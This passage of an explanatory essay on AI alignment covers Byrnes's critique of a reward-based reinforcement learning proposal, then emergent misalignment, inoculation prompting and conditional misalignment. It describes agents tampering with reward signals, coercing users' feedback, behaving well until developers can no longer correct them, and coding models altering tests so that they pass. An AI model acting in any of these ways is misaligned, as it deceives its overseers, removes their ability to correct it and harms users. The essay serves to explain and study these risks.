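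Byrnes replied within weeks, agreeing that future AI will probably rely more on reinforcement learning but disagreeing that this proposal would make it safe. The fitness assistant could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and the Spanish tutor could bribe the examiner. If the reward also depends on the user's satisfaction, a powerful enough agent could force her to say that she is satisfied. Byrnes argues that the upper level doesn't help if every reward it can choose leads to dangerous behaviour.

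A reader objected that an agent would learn its values while it was still too weak to force anyone to give good feedback. Byrnes replied that a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong one still discovers when to sacrifice it. He expects a capable agent likewise to find useful exceptions to its early lessons.

The deeper disagreement is about trial and error. Developers now train an agent, look for bad behaviour, change the reward or the environment and try again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time and will produce impressive and profitable systems, but that it will stop working when an agent can foresee that its developers will change it if they dislike its behaviour. The agent could then plan around this by behaving well until the developers can no longer correct it.

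Silver and Sutton recognise part of this danger. They write that agents with long-term goals will give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that this requires a high level of trust. Silver also said in a podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. The two-level design gives the agent a reason to influence the user's feedback if it can. One can still defend their view by arguing that developers will find and fix the serious problems before any agent can do irreversible harm, but the design doesn't support that claim about timing.

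Byrnes's criticism is stronger than his alternative, since he doesn't have a reward function he trusts either. He thinks one probably exists, because people can be both capable and kind, but he says we should stay open to the possibility that nobody can find it.

### What a model learns from cheating

Researchers have started to test how the behaviour language models learn in training generalises. *Emergent misalignment* is when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that it can result from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind that companies use for their products. Another paper found that learning to cheat on harmless tasks can also generalise to other misaligned behaviour.

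A reward function can't explain this by itself. Suppose a coding model gets full marks for altering the tests it was meant to pass. The reward applies only to coding, not to how the model should treat people or whether it should accept being shut down. But cheating on a test is consistent with many broader dispositions, including "exploit mistakes in grading" and "ignore what people want". The training data may not separate them, just as the town with gates didn't separate two rules about asking.

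One proposed remedy keeps the reward the same and changes the prompt that introduces the task. With *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training to do what they don't want it to do later. Papers on the method report that this can make the model behave better in tests without the instruction.

The policy-gradient formula suggests why this could work. Training makes an action more likely after a particular history, and the prompt is part of that history. A model that alters the tests is practising disobedience if its instructions forbid this, but the same action with the same reward is compatible with obedience if they allow it. Similarly, if the owner put up a sign reading "couriers may cross without asking", a courier robot that did so would get no practice in ignoring owners.

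But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A related post by Maxime Riché and a co-author argues that the same kind of conditional learning confounds results on inoculation prompting. Suppose a model cheats in training whenever the prompt says that cheating is fine. It may have learned less bad behaviour overall, or it may have learned to cheat only when it sees such a sentence:

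| Test after training | If the model learned less bad behaviour | If the model learned to cheat on cue |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary request | behaves well | behaves well |
| request that resembles the training prompt | behaves well | cheats |

A test with ordinary requests gives the same result in both cases. To tell the two apart, developers have to test with prompts like those used in training, and they may not know which features of a prompt act as the cue. A user could then set off the behaviour by accident with a message that contains similar features.
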